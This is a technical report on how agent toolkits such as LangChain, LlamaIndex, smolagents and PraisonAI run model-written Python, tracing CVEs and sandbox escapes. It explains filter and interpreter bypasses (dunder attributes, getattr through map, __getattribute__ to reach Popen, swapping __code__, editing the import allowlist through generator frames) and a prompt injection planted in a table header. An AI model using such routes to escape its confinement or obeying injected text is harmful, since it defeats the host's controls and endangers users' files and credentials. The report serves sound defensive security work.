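# How agent toolkits released since 2024 run code written by a model

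## Running code written by a model, and what LangChain and LlamaIndex got wrong

An agent toolkit, or SDK (software development kit), is a software library for building programs in which a language model chooses and takes actions. The model only produces text, so the toolkit sends it a request, reads the reply, carries out the action that the reply specifies, and passes the result back to the model or on to the user. In many toolkits, one possible action is to run code, usually Python, that the model has just written. This lets the program do things that nobody programmed in advance, but it also means that a computer runs code no person has read.

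LangChain and LlamaIndex, two open-source frameworks that appeared in late 2022, were the first popular libraries to run code written by a model. By May 2024 LangChain's main repository had over 81,900 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub, according to the security company Palo Alto Networks. Through 2023 and 2024 researchers kept finding ways to make features of both frameworks run an attacker's commands, and both projects changed how they ship those features. The newer toolkits from Hugging Face, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), CrewAI, PraisonAI and Pydantic mostly date from 2024 or later, when much of this was already public.

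### One question, from prompt to result

LlamaIndex's PandasQueryEngine answers questions about tables using pandas, a widely used Python library where a table is called a "dataframe". In the example from LlamaIndex's guide, *Pandas Query Engine*, a table lists the populations of Toronto, Tokyo and Berlin, and the user asks which city has the highest population.

The engine first assembles a prompt. It contains a statement that the model is working with a dataframe named df, a printout of the table's first rows, the user's question, and a few instructions, among them to turn the question into executable Python and to print only the expression. The model replies with a single line:

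`df['city'][df['population'].idxmax()]`

The model's reply finds the row with the largest population and reads off its city. The engine treats this reply as a program. The source code in *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024), an advisory from the AI security company HiddenLayer, shows the steps. The engine parses the text into an abstract syntax tree (AST), the tree of operations that Python builds from source code before running it. It runs every statement except the last, evaluates the last one as an expression, and converts the value to text, which here is "Tokyo". An optional setting sends that value back to the model, which puts it into a full sentence.

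All the Python runs on the host, the machine and process that run the developer's application, with its files and credentials. The same process is also the harness, the trusted program that calls the model, routes its actions and holds credentials and approvals. Python has two built-in functions for running text as code, `exec` for statements and `eval` for expressions, and both run code the model wrote in the same way as code the developer wrote. The prompt also includes a printout of the table, so anyone who can put text into the table can put text in front of the model.

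### Why let a model write code

Structured tool calls are a more cautious design than running code written by a model. The model names one function from a fixed list and supplies its arguments, usually in JSON, and the toolkit calls the function. The developer therefore knows in advance every function the model can use. In a code agent, the model instead writes its actions as code to be run.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, built its toolkit smolagents around code agents, and *Secure code execution*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, explains why. A program can nest one action inside another, repeat it in a loop, or define a function once and reuse it. It can also keep intermediate results. If an action generates an image, the program can store it in a variable and pass it to the next step, whereas JSON has no natural place for it. Suppose an agent must look up fifty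 cities and report the largest. With one structured call per city, fifty results pass through the model's context. A code agent can instead write one loop that collects the figures in a list, then print only the largest city's name. Hugging Face adds that code can express anything a computer can do, and that models have seen plenty of it in training.

Hugging Face has a product to promote, but it also cites research in which code proved the better format. It acknowledges that code agents give the model more power over the developer's system, which increases the risk. Code's generality makes it both useful and hard to confine.

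### How harmful code arises

Hugging Face lists four ways an agent can end up running something harmful. One is that the model makes a mistake, such as writing a destructive command while trying to help. Hugging Face rates this risk as low but says people have observed cases. Another is that someone has tampered with the model, or with the service that runs it, so that it produces malicious code. Hugging Face calls this extremely unlikely for well-known models on secure infrastructure. It gives no figures for either judgement.

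The other two routes need an adversary but no tampering with the model. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page an agent opens, and the model follows them. The other is a hostile user typing the attack directly into an agent that is open to the public. Palo Alto Networks observes that it is generally difficult to tell a valid query from an injection, which is why toolkits have put their defences after the model, at the point where its code is about to run.

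### Filters, sandboxes and approvals

One kind of defence inspects the code. A restricted interpreter runs Python inside the host process but refuses operations judged dangerous; smolagents has one. It may permit only listed operations (an allowlist) or refuse only listed ones (a blocklist). A simpler filter checks the code's abstract syntax tree (AST) once, then passes the code to ordinary Python.

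Another kind accepts that the code may be hostile and runs it elsewhere. A remote sandbox is a separate container or virtual machine, local or hosted, in which the generated code runs. A sandbox escape is code reaching files, processes or commands that its confinement was meant to keep from it, and people use the phrase for restricted interpreters too. How hard an escape is depends on the type of isolation:

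- A process is a running program with its own memory. The operating system keeps other programs out of that memory, but a process normally has all the files and network access of the user who started it.
- A container is a group of processes that sees its own file system, network and process list. It still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host.
- A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is an ordinary program that handles most of a container's requests to the operating system itself, so that the code inside touches less of the real kernel.
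- A virtual machine is a simulated computer with a kernel of its own, which a thin layer of software called a hypervisor keeps apart from the host.
- WebAssembly is a compact instruction format. The program that runs it gives the code a private block of memory, and no files or network beyond what the surrounding application chooses to pass in.

The first four are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. WebAssembly is hard to place on that scale because its strength depends on the quality of the program that runs it and on how much the application passes in.

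Some toolkits add an approval prompt, which pauses the agent until a person accepts or refuses an action. The LangChain and LlamaIndex features described below had no built-in sandbox or approval prompt, only filters added after the first disclosures.

### LangChain: word problems that ran Python

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), dated 5 April 2023, describes a flaw in LLMMathChain, a LangChain feature for answering mathematical questions. In versions through 0.0.131, a user could type a prompt injection that ran arbitrary code through Python's `exec`, and so take control of the process running the feature.

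Three months later, the same weakness turned up in a related feature, PALChain. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023), an advisory database entry dated 3 July, reports that attackers could run arbitrary code through PALChain, again by way of `exec`. PAL stands for program-aided language models, a technique in which the model writes a program for a problem and Python does the calculation. For word problems, PALChain prompts the model to write a function named "solution", adds a line that calls the function and prints the answer, and runs the code. In the attack that Palo Alto Networks describes, the user's "question" is an instruction to load Python's operating-system module and list the files in the current directory. The model includes this in its code, and the server runs it.

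To repair PALChain, LangChain added a filter that parsed the code into an AST and checked it against two settings before the code ran. With imports switched off, the filter rejected any import statement, the usual way to load modules in Python. With command execution switched off, it rejected any call to a function on a blocklist of four names: system, exec, execfile and eval.

The researchers at Palo Alto Networks got past the check with `__import__`, a built-in Python function that loads a module whose name is passed as text. The check for import statements missed it because a call to `__import__` appears in the syntax tree as an ordinary function call, and `__import__` was not among the four blocked names. The generated code could therefore load the module that starts other programs. Palo Alto Networks contacted LangChain on 1 September 2023, and a day later LangChain put a warning on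 the package's download page. LangChain fixed the flaw by extending the blocklist. *CVE-2023-44467 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, classes the flaw as a bypass of the fix for CVE-2023-36258 and lists 0.0.306 as the first fixed version of LangChain.

That fix lasted a few months. On 26 February 2024, INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published *CVE-2024-27444* (2024), which describes a bypass of the fix and rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. The bypass used dunder attributes, which are Python attributes with double underscores around their names, such as `__class__`, that expose the language's internals. A program can follow these attributes from almost any harmless value to its class, then to the ancestor that all classes share, and then down to every other class in memory. Some of those classes lead to the functions that a blocklist is meant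 to block. INCIBE lists eight attributes that the filter had let through.

A later version of LangChain's PALChain forbids six function names and nine attributes. LangChain acknowledges in a code comment beside them that these guardrails "are not a replacement for a proper sandbox." That is correct, because Python offers many ways to reach the same function, and a blocklist stops only the ones its author thought of. Both bypasses used standard, documented parts of the language.

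Meanwhile, LangChain had added another maths feature with the same defect. LLMSymbolicMathChain entered the code on 5 October 2023, about a month after the Palo Alto Networks report. It passed the model's output to a function in SymPy, a Python algebra library, that uses `eval` to turn text into a formula. In September 2024, INCIBE's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024) recorded the flaw as another route to arbitrary code execution, also with a severity score of 9.8. A developer who checked LangChain's source for calls to `exec` or `eval` could have missed the danger because the call was in SymPy.

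### LlamaIndex: a filter with pandas on its allowlist

The PandasQueryEngine first appeared in the catalogue on 15 August 2023. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2023-39662* (2023), a remote attacker could run arbitrary code through it in LlamaIndex 0.7.13 and earlier. LlamaIndex responded by replacing Python's exec and eval with two filtering functions, safe_exec and safe_eval. An older edition of LlamaIndex's *Pandas Query Engine* guide, written while the filter was in place, said the engine had measures to "prevent arbitrary code execution", such as a ban on dunder methods and a restricted set of global names.

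NVD's *CVE-2024-3098 Detail* (10 April 2024) describes a flaw in safe_eval that let attackers bypass the fix for CVE-2023-39662. The function didn't check its input well enough, so an attacker could get around its restrictions on methods. The demonstration created a file on the victim's machine.

HiddenLayer's finding of the same summer is more instructive because the attack broke none of the filter's rules. By then the filter let generated code import only nine modules. Three of them (math, time and datetime) are in Python's standard library. The other six, including pandas, are large third-party packages for data and charts. Pandas can read and write files anywhere the process can. It can also load objects stored in Python's pickle format, including from a web address, and loading a pickle can run code.

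HiddenLayer turned this into an attack that needs no access to the application. The attacker publishes a one-column table and uses the column's name to tell the model that there is no table and that it must return a certain expression word for word. A user loads the table and asks an innocent question. The engine copies the table's header and first rows into the prompt, and the model returns the attacker's expression. The filter lets the expression through because it calls an allowed library. Pandas then downloads and opens the attacker's pickle, and the code inside runs on the user's machine.

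A thread on LlamaIndex's community forum suggests how the allowlist came to be so wide. A user complained that the engine refused to let generated code call pandas directly, which the user needed to convert values to numbers. The user was told that this access should be there, perhaps as a recent addition. HiddenLayer's attack depended on that access. A data tool is not much use if it can't call its data library, so there will always be pressure to allow it, but allowing a whole library allows every operation in it.

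HiddenLayer reported the problem on 6 June 2024. LlamaIndex replied the same day that its security policy exempts code in its experimental package from CVEs, because the danger is already known and heavily flagged in the documentation. HiddenLayer published its findings in August.

### What the two projects changed

Both projects moved the risky features into experimental packages, and neither ended up with a filter it was willing to vouch for. On 21 July 2023, LangChain's co-founder Harrison Chase (2023), in *remove CVEs (#8092)*, began moving the features with CVEs, including PALChain, into an experimental part of the project, and noted "Zero changes to functionality". Ten days later, LangChain (2023) announced the separate package, langchain_experimental, under the heading "Goodbye CVEs". LlamaIndex moved the PandasQueryEngine to its own experimental package, and its guide now warns developers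 that arbitrary code execution is possible and advises against production use without heavy sandboxing or virtual machines. LangChain's *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl* also added a setting called allow_dangerous_code, which is off by default, and PALChain now stops with an error until the developer turns it on. NVD's *CVE-2024-38459 Detail* treats the lack of an opt-in step in versions of the experimental package before 0.0.61 as a separate vulnerability, resulting from an incomplete fix for CVE-2024-27444.

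This approach is defensible because a library's maintainers cannot know where developers will deploy it, and Palo Alto Networks itself notes that mitigation depends heavily on how people use the library. A flag with "dangerous" in its name is hard to overlook, and it leaves the decision to the developer, who knows the deployment. But once the developer sets the flag, the code runs in the same process as before.

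LangChain's package was still widely downloaded despite its experimental label. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, counted about 2.5 million downloads in a month as of June 2026, after LangChain had archived the repository. Automated builds inflate such counts, so the number of users is far smaller. On the download page, LangChain says that it is winding the package down and that the lack of a security notice on a piece of code does not mean the code is safe. LlamaIndex's exemption can also leave organisations unaware of flaws. Many rely on scanners that compare their installed packages with the CVE catalogue, so they may never learn of a flaw that has no entry.

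### Five mistakes

Five mistakes run through this history, and they make a usable yardstick for the toolkits that came later.

1. Running code in the host process by default. The test is what happens to a developer who accepts every default setting. An isolated option somewhere in the documentation does not help the many who never look for it.
2. Treating a filter on Python as a security boundary. A filter can usefully catch a model's honest errors. It becomes a mistake when the vendor promises that it will stop an attacker, as LlamaIndex once did, or when nothing else stands between the code and the host.
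3. Repairing that filter one name at a time. The sign of it is an advisory that describes a bypass of the previous fix. PALChain collected two of these in six months.
4. Hiding code execution behind an innocent-looking feature. Nobody who adds a maths helper or a table query to an application has reason to expect `exec` underneath. Either the feature's name or a required setting should make it plain.
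5. Leaving unclear who is responsible for isolation. A toolkit may supply the sandbox or leave it to the developer, and either is defensible if the vendor states it where the developer will see it. The trouble starts when a vendor ships a filter, disclaims it in a policy file and declines to catalogue its failures, so that each side can suppose the other has dealt with the matter.

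## smolagents: a restricted Python interpreter and the escapes from it

Hugging Face released version 1.0.0 of smolagents on 31 December 2024, according to PyPI, the index from which most developers install Python libraries. By then both bypasses of PALChain's filter had been public for at least ten months. PALChain inspected the model's code once and passed it to Python's `exec`. Hugging Face's engineers went much further and wrote an interpreter of their own, LocalPythonExecutor, which carries out the model's program one operation at a time and can stop it at any of them. Researchers still found ways out. Three CVEs, the latest from March 2026, describe code that got past the interpreter's rules and could run commands on the host. (Another, CVE-2025-14931, concerns the toolkit's remote executors.)

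### How the interpreter runs a program

The toolkit's main agent, CodeAgent, has its model write each action as a short Python program. Suppose a user asks for the average of three temperatures and the model writes this:

```
import statistics
temperatures = [18, 21, 24]
print(statistics.mean(temperatures))
```

LocalPythonExecutor parses the text into an AST with three branches: an import, an assignment, and a call to `mean` inside a call to `print`. It then walks the tree, handling each kind of node it supports with a function that does what Python would have done, with added checks.

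1. For the import, it looks for "statistics" in its allowlist. By default the list has eleven modules from Python's standard library, among them math, random, datetime and re (for text patterns), and the developer can add others. Since statistics is on the list, the interpreter loads the real module.
2. For the assignment, it builds the list of numbers and stores it under the name "temperatures" in a table of its own. The table survives until the model's next program, so a later step can use the same list.
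3. For the call to `mean`, it finds the function in the module and runs it, which gives 21. It inspects what comes back and raises an error if the value is a module or function that the program should not have.
4. For the call to `print`, it writes the 21 to a log. The toolkit sends the log to the model, which decides what to do next.

The interpreter also counts elementary operations to keep a program from running indefinitely. A `while` loop stops after a million iterations, and later releases add a 30-second time limit. Any operation that nobody has written a function to handle raises an error. The interpreter is therefore an allowlist for the Python language itself, and LocalPythonExecutor won't run a new Python feature until someone adds support for it. PALChain's filter, by contrast, allowed anything it didn't explicitly block.

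### A blocked route through the random module

Hugging Face's guide to secure code execution shows four harmful snippets and the errors they produce. The first is a shell command, which fails because it isn't valid Python. The second tries to import os, the module for operating-system services, and fails because os isn't on the allowlist. The third is an endless loop, which the interpreter stops after a million iterations. The fourth imports random, which is on the allowlist, and tries to use it to run a system command.

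In ordinary Python this works because an imported module becomes an attribute of the module that imported it. The random module imports os, under the private name `_os`, to use some operating system services. Any code with access to random can therefore use `random._os` to reach the real os module, including the function that runs shell commands. PALChain's early filter would have caught this snippet only because "system", the name of the last function, was one of the four names it blocked. Another os function that runs commands would have got through.

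LocalPythonExecutor stops the program earlier. It evaluates `random._os` as a separate operation, finds that the result is a module, compares the module's true name, rather than its alias, with the allowlist and raises the error "Forbidden access to module: os". Checking values is clearly better than checking names, but it protects only against values that the interpreter examines, and a Python program can do a lot that the interpreter doesn't examine.

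### Why Python is hard to confine from the inside

LocalPythonExecutor interprets the program's syntax. The values that the program handles are ordinary Python objects, in the same memory as the developer's application.

They therefore carry the same dunder attributes that let attackers past PALChain's filter. From the number 5, these attributes lead to the class of whole numbers and then to `object`, the ancestor of every class, which can list all the classes built directly on it. A running application usually has hundreds of these classes, from every library it has loaded, including libraries that the generated code may not import. They often include `Popen`, from the standard module `subprocess`, which the generated code can use to run a command on the host without importing anything. Functions offer another route because each links to the global variables of the module that defined it.

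An interpreter that works with real Python objects has to block these links at every point where a program might follow them. It can't remove them, because debuggers, testing tools and Python's own class system use them.

There are many such points because ordinary Python still executes many of the program's operations. When a program calls a built-in function such as `sorted`, the interpreter starts the call and Python's compiled code carries it out. The interpreter's rules don't apply again until the call returns. Python also runs some methods automatically, without a visible call in the program. For example, converting an object to text runs its `__str__` method, and adding two objects runs `__add__`.

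The interpreter also keeps its own records as Python objects. Its import allowlist is a list of module names in a variable called `authorized_imports`, and code that reaches the list can add a name. The operating system's kernel holds the rules that confine a container, so the program inside can't change them this way.

### From blocklist to allowlist in the spring of 2025

Hugging Face tightened the interpreter quickly. Safety, a company that tracks flaws in Python packages, keeps a copy of the release notes in *Smolagents*. They show that version 1.10.0, released on 5 March 2025, began to check whether an operation returned a built-in function or a module from a list of dangerous ones. Nine days later, version 1.11.0 extended the check to all evaluations and reversed the rule, so that the interpreter refused every module the developer hadn't authorised and every dunder attribute. This was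 a better response to the problem than LangChain's, which had been to keep lengthening PALChain's blocklist.

One of the project's maintainers announced the inspection of returned values in a post on Hugging Face. The post lists os.system, subprocess, exec and shutil (a module for copying and deleting files) as examples of what the check blocks. It also warns that local execution "is NEVER 100% safe" and recommends a Docker container or a hosted sandbox from the company E2B to anyone who needs true isolation.

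Version 1.13.0, released on 2 April 2025, loosened the rules slightly. When a developer authorised a library, generated code could use all its parts except those on a blocklist. For example, numpy, the standard library for numerical work, has a part called numpy.random. The maintainers had debated whether developers should have to name each part they wanted to allow. They wrote in the release notes that this would be safer, but that their choice was "much more practical". Practicality had also put pandas on LlamaIndex's allowlist; in smolagents it brought back a blocklist, this time for parts of authorised libraries.

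### CVE-2025-5120: a built-in function without a guard

Version 1.14.0 came out on 18 April 2025. Three days later, according to the date in Vulners' *CVE-2025-5120*, someone reported an escape to huntr, a website that pays researchers for reporting flaws in open-source AI software. huntr's *huggingface / smolagents* credits the user superboy-zjc with the find and lists a $250 payment, the site's rate for a high-severity flaw in smolagents.

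Miggo's *CVE-2025-5120*, the security company's analysis of the fix, explains how the escape worked. Python's built-in function `getattr` fetches an attribute by its name, given as text. LocalPythonExecutor let generated code use the real `getattr`, which applies none of the interpreter's rules. A program could therefore use it to fetch attributes of an allowed module that the interpreter would have blocked using the usual dotted form. Miggo's example is the `warnings` module, which holds a reference to `sys`. The `sys` module keeps a table of every module the process has loaded, which normally includes `os`.

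The interpreter inspected returned values to block forbidden modules, but it checked only the final value of a whole expression. A program could get around this by having Python's built-in `map`, which applies a function to each item in a list, call `getattr`. Python's own code then fetched the attributes, and the interpreter received only a list, a type it treated as safe, so the check passed.

Hugging Face fixed this in version 1.17.0, released on 27 May 2025. According to Miggo's reading, the fix wraps each such function in a guard before the program receives it. The guard checks the result of every call, including calls that `map` makes. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, published on 27 July, attributes the escape to modules and functions on the allowlist.

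Different bodies gave the flaw different severity scores on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), a page on the tracking site cvefeed, lists a 7.6 from huntr and a 10.0 that NVD added on 7 August. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), an entry in a database of Python flaws, lists a 9.9.

Most of the gap arises because huntr assumed that the attack needs some action by a user and that the damage stays within the vulnerable component, while NVD assumed neither. Whether a user has to act depends on the application. An attacker can type directly into a public chatbot, but has to wait for a private assistant to open a malicious web page. NVD is surely right about the damage, because the escape lets code run outside the interpreter. huntr also rated the loss of confidential data as low, which seems wrong because the escaped code can read every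 file the application can read.

### CVE-2025-9959: asking for the attribute by name

Natan Nehorai, a researcher at the software company JFrog, found the next escape. It uses only the links between objects, so it works without any allowed module. JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape*, published on 3 September 2025, rates its severity 7.6.

Since March the interpreter had refused to read dunder attributes such as `__class__`, but it still allowed calls to dunder methods. One of these is `__getattribute__`, which Python uses internally to look up attributes. Code could read a banned attribute by calling this method with the attribute's name as a string.

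In JFrog's demonstration, the program defines a function that does nothing. It uses the lookup method to go from the function to its class, and from there to `object`. It then lists the classes in memory, finds `Popen` in the list and uses it to start a host program that sends a web request to a test server. Palo Alto Networks had bypassed PALChain's filter in a similar way, by passing a forbidden module's name as text to a function the filter allowed.

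According to OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025), the flaw affected every version before 1.21.0. Hugging Face had released 1.21.0 on 7 August, four weeks before JFrog published. The fix made the interpreter block calls to dunder methods, except three that ordinary programs often need: `__init__`, which sets up a new object, and `__str__` and `__repr__`, which turn an object into text.

JFrog advises developers to upgrade and to avoid using the local interpreter with a CodeAgent. It suggests the toolkit's WebAssembly executor instead, but Hugging Face has since dropped that option.

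JFrog also says that an attacker needs a prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious code. Hugging Face's guide for version 1.13.0 describes a much harder requirement. It links to examples of attacks on the interpreter and says that running them requires a supply-chain attack, meaning that someone has tampered with the model. The same guide lists prompt injection as a danger a few paragraphs earlier, and nothing about these escapes rules it out. However, JFrog passed its program straight to the interpreter, which proves that the program escapes but doesn't show how often an injected instruction would get a given model to write it.

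### CVE-2026-4963: three ways round the repair

On 11 March 2026, a researcher using the name Eric-z sent three reports within five minutes to VulDB, a vulnerability database that also issues CVEs. Each report described a way around the fix for CVE-2025-9959. VulDB accepted one, marked the other two as duplicates and put all three under a single number. The affected version was 1.25.0.dev0, a development version.

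The accepted report, *HuggingFace smolagents 1.25.0.dev0 CWE-693* (Eric-z, 2026), concerns augmented assignment, such as `total += 5`, which reads a value, changes it and stores the result. The target can also be an attribute of an object. LocalPythonExecutor's main routine for reading attributes refused dunder names, but its separate code for augmented assignment read and wrote attributes without that check. Eric-z used this to reach `__code__`, the attribute that holds a Python function's compiled instructions. The attack captures the instructions of a harmless function, replaces them with altered ones and calls the function. Real Python then runs the new instructions directly, so none of LocalPythonExecutor's rules apply to them.

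Another report describes a bypass through with-blocks, which Python programs use to clean up after a task, for instance by closing a file. Python runs an object's `__enter__` method when the block starts and its `__exit__` method when the block ends. The smolagents interpreter no longer let generated code call these methods by name, but Eric-z found that its own routine for with-blocks called them directly and skipped the check. An attacker can define a class with hostile code in its `__enter__` method and use the class in a with-block.

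The remaining report describes an escape through one of the check's deliberate exceptions. The repair permitted `__str__` because so many programs define it, but a program that defines a class also decides what its `__str__` method does. Eric-z put hostile code in that method and ran it by converting an object of the class to text. The whole escape takes eight lines of Python.

In the with-block and text-conversion attacks, the hostile code changes `authorized_imports`, the interpreter's allowlist. It starts with a generator, a function that can pause and resume later. Python stores a paused function's local variables in an object called a frame, which a program can reach through the generator. LocalPythonExecutor is itself written in Python and runs the generator for the program, so the frame also gives access to variables of the interpreter, including `authorized_imports`. The hostile code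 adds a forbidden module to the list (`subprocess` in the with-block attack, `os` in the text-conversion attack) and then imports it, which the import check allows because the module is now on the list.

The attributes that lead from a generator to those variables have no double underscores in their names, so a rule about dunder attributes doesn't cover them. Fixing only with-blocks and `__str__` would therefore seem to leave the more serious hole open to any code that reaches a frame by another path.

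Eric-z argues that an injected instruction should easily get a model to write these programs because they look like natural Python. That is plausible for a class with a `__str__` method, which is common in Python code. But the steps for reproducing the attacks run the code directly in the interpreter, so, like JFrog's demonstration, they don't test whether a model would write it.

One remedy is to support less of the language. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about medicines and runs code written by a model. The agent rejects any program that contains a class definition, a with-block or a `while` loop, and it allows four standard modules. In place of the one object the program needs, it passes a stand-in that blocks access to dunder names. All three of Eric-z's attacks define a class, so the rule against class definitions would stop each of them as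 written. If a program breaks a rule, the agent discards it and runs a plain search with the original question. These limits are practical for an agent that only looks up medicines, but smolagents is meant for any task, and models routinely use classes and with-blocks in their code.

### Severity scores and a missing repair

CVE-2026-4963 lets an attacker run any command on the host, as CVE-2025-5120 does, but its scores are far lower. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) lists 7.5 under version 2 of the scoring system, 6.3 under version 3 and 2.1 under version 4. stack.watch's *Smolagents Huggingface Smolagents*, which averages each product's scores by year, gives smolagents 10.0 for 2025 and 6.3 for 2026. The difference comes from the people doing the scoring, so the lower average doesn't show that the toolkit's flaws have become milder. A developer is better off looking at what an attacker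 gains from each flaw.

No database lists a fixed version. Snyk's *smolagents@1.26.0*, a security company's page on the newest release as of July 2026, lists the text-conversion escape as affecting version 1.21.0 and everything after it. That starting point makes sense because 1.21.0 introduced the exception for `__str__`. Kodem's *CVE-2026-4963* ends the affected range at 1.25.0.dev0, the version that Eric-z tested, so a scanner that relied on it would pass version 1.26.0, which Snyk lists as affected. Without a listed fix, it is safer to assume that the escapes still work.

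NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* states that the vendor "did not respond in any way", but publication came only sixteen days after Eric-z's reports. huntr's page for smolagents gives 43 days for a first response and 97 for a fix, so two weeks of silence proves little. The lack of any listed fix months later is harder to excuse, at least for anyone who regards the interpreter as a security measure.

### What allowed libraries can do without an escape

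Some attacks on smolagents break none of the interpreter's rules. In *Autonomous AI Agents*, Ben Williams (2025) of the security consultancy NCC Group examined what happens when developers extend the allowlist. Williams used the settings from an example in Hugging Face's course on agents, which more than 100,000 people had signed up for. The example authorises six extra libraries, including pandas and numpy, without warning about the risks.

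Williams gave an agent those settings and no tools, and ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. In one prompt, Williams told the agent to use only the permitted libraries to read source files that might belong to an AI agent, such as "config.py" and "secrets.py". In another, Williams told it to write a new Python file to disk. Both prompts worked, though not every time. An attacker who can read and write files this way can overwrite the agent's own code, and the host will run the attacker's version the next time the application starts.

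HiddenLayer had shown LlamaIndex the same problem with pandas a year earlier. Unlike LlamaIndex, smolagents leaves pandas off its default list, so the developer has to add it. Williams typed the instructions directly, as a hostile user would. In a prompt injection, the same instructions would arrive in a web page or a file, and the model might be less likely to follow them. Williams advises leaving the default list alone and writing a specific tool, with its own limits, for each thing the agent needs to do.

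Similarly, *Hugging Face smolagents 1.24.0 Server-Side Request Forgery* (Choco094late, February 2026) observed that if a developer authorises `requests`, a popular Python library for fetching web pages, generated code can contact any address that the host can reach, including a company's internal services and the metadata services that cloud providers run inside their networks. Those metadata services can give credentials to the machine that requests them. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a trusted server to make requests that the outsider couldn't make. VulDB issued CVE-2026-2654 for this vulnerability.

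It is debatable whether this is a flaw in smolagents. Miggo's *CVE-2026-2654* calls it a design weakness and does not identify a faulty line of code. A developer who authorises a networking library has asked for network access, and LocalPythonExecutor has never filtered addresses. But a developer who believes the code runs in a sandbox may well expect the sandbox to block access to the internal network, as a properly configured container can. The severity scores reflect this disagreement, ranging from 5.3 to 9.8 in Tenable's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026). Snyk lists no fixed version for this one either, and it is hard to see what would fix it other than a filter on every connection.

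### The reports that huntr turned down

superboy-zjc's escape is the only one of 23 smolagents reports on huntr's page that earned money. huntr closed three as duplicates and ten as "informative", a label that bug-bounty sites generally use for reports that may be accurate but don't count as a vulnerability. It marked another five as not applicable and three as spam, and one reporter withdrew.

Judging by their titles, many of these reports deserved little attention, such as one about the system prompt leaking, but others concern the interpreter directly. Two of the three duplicates describe escapes from LocalPythonExecutor, which suggests that several people found a way out independently. One of those two escapes used content that the agent found on the internet. The user jackfromeast reported "Sandbox Escapes" from version 1.13.0, the release before the one named in CVE-2025-5120, and huntr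 closed that report as informative.

A report closed as informative normally gets no CVE, so the number of CVEs is a poor measure of how often people have broken the interpreter, and scanners that rely on CVEs can miss those escapes. LlamaIndex's policy of refusing CVEs for experimental code had the same effect, although LlamaIndex put its policy in writing.

### From "designed for security" to "not a security sandbox"

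Hugging Face has changed its description of the interpreter a good deal. In an early edition of the guide, it called the interpreter "designed for security" and recommended a remote sandbox to developers who wanted to be "extra cautious". It admitted that the solution was "not watertight", but gave a mild example of the danger, a model that fills the hard drive by saving thousands of images. It considered this unlikely if the developer had chosen the model.

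By version 1.13.0, in April 2025, the guide warned more bluntly that the interpreter was "certainly not watertight, as no local python sandbox can really be". It said that the only way to run generated code securely was to isolate it from the local environment. Hugging Face still reassured readers that it had used the interpreter widely without ever observing any damage. That may well be true, but ordinary use doesn't show how well the interpreter withstands deliberate attacks.

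The documentation for version 1.25.0, released on 14 May 2026, is contradictory about whether LocalPythonExecutor can safely run untrusted code. In the package introduction, Roucher (2026), in *smolagents 1.25.0*, states that it "is not a security sandbox", that it can be bypassed, and that it must not be used as a security boundary. The reference manual for the same release, Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, describes the restrictions on imports and built-in functions as "making it suitable for running untrusted code". All three escapes were public by then. A developer who looked up the class in the manual, where developers usually look, would have been wrongly told that it was safe for untrusted code.

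Hugging Face corrected the manual in version 1.26.0. The description now reads "It is not a security sandbox" and recommends a remote executor for untrusted code. The introduction's warning first appears in the sources between January and May 2026, around the time of Eric-z's reports. Hugging Face may have decided to answer such reports by withdrawing its promise of security, which would also explain why no fix has appeared.

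### An honest label on an unsafe default

There is a good case for how Hugging Face now presents the interpreter. LocalPythonExecutor still catches accidental errors in a model's code, such as an endless loop or a careless attempt to delete files, and it needs no account or container. This makes it a useful safety net for someone learning to build agents on a laptop with their own prompts and a reputable model. Hugging Face now states plainly what the interpreter can't stop. That is better than promising that the next fix will be the last, because Python has no sound way to confine code within a process. The name of the toolkit's agent, CodeAgent, also makes it obvious that code will run, unlike the name LLMMathChain.

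A developer who follows the quick-start example in PyPI's *smolagents*, the introduction to version 1.26.0, creates a CodeAgent with a web search tool and doesn't name an executor. The generated code therefore runs in LocalPythonExecutor, on the host, with the application's files and credentials. The agent also reads web pages, which is how Hugging Face's own guide says a prompt injection would arrive. The same introduction also shows a command that starts an agent with web search and authorises pandas and numpy, two of the libraries that Williams had used to read and write files ten months before version 1.25.0. The warning not to use the interpreter for untrusted code appears further down the page.

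smolagents repeats the first of the earlier frameworks' mistakes by running code in the host process by default. The warning helps only people who read it and then change the setting. PALChain now won't run until the developer turns on allow_dangerous_code, whereas smolagents requires no such decision. Making a remote sandbox the default would put off beginners, who would have to install Docker or open an account before their first agent ran, but requiring them to name an executor would add only one word to the quick-start example.

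## PraisonAI and Agenta: filtering Python by name

PraisonAI is an open-source toolkit for running teams of agents. Its code tool, `execute_code`, checks a program once for forbidden names and then passes it to ordinary Python, an approach closer to LangChain's PALChain than to smolagents. Between April and June 2026, researchers published five ways to bypass that check. Agenta, a platform for building and testing applications that use language models, relied on an established library for confining Python, but its users could still access the operating system.

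### How execute_code runs a program

Suppose the model writes a short program that adds up a list of prices and prints the total. By default, as OSV's *GHSA-qf73-2hrx-xprp* (2026) explains, execute_code writes a launcher script to disk and starts it as a subprocess, a second Python process that the first one creates. The launcher handles the program in three steps:

1. It parses the program into an AST and searches the tree. It rejects import statements, attributes on a list of forbidden names, and calls to certain functions, such as `exec` and `open`.
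2. It prepares a reduced set of built-in functions. The program gets `print`, `len` and `range`, for example. In place of the real `getattr`, it gets a guarded version that refuses any name starting with an underscore.
3. It runs the program with Python's `exec` and the reduced set, and returns whatever the program printed.

The price program passes, but the program that averaged three temperatures in smolagents would fail at the first step because it imports a module. The tool also has a direct mode, which runs the program in the host process instead of a subprocess, after similar checks.

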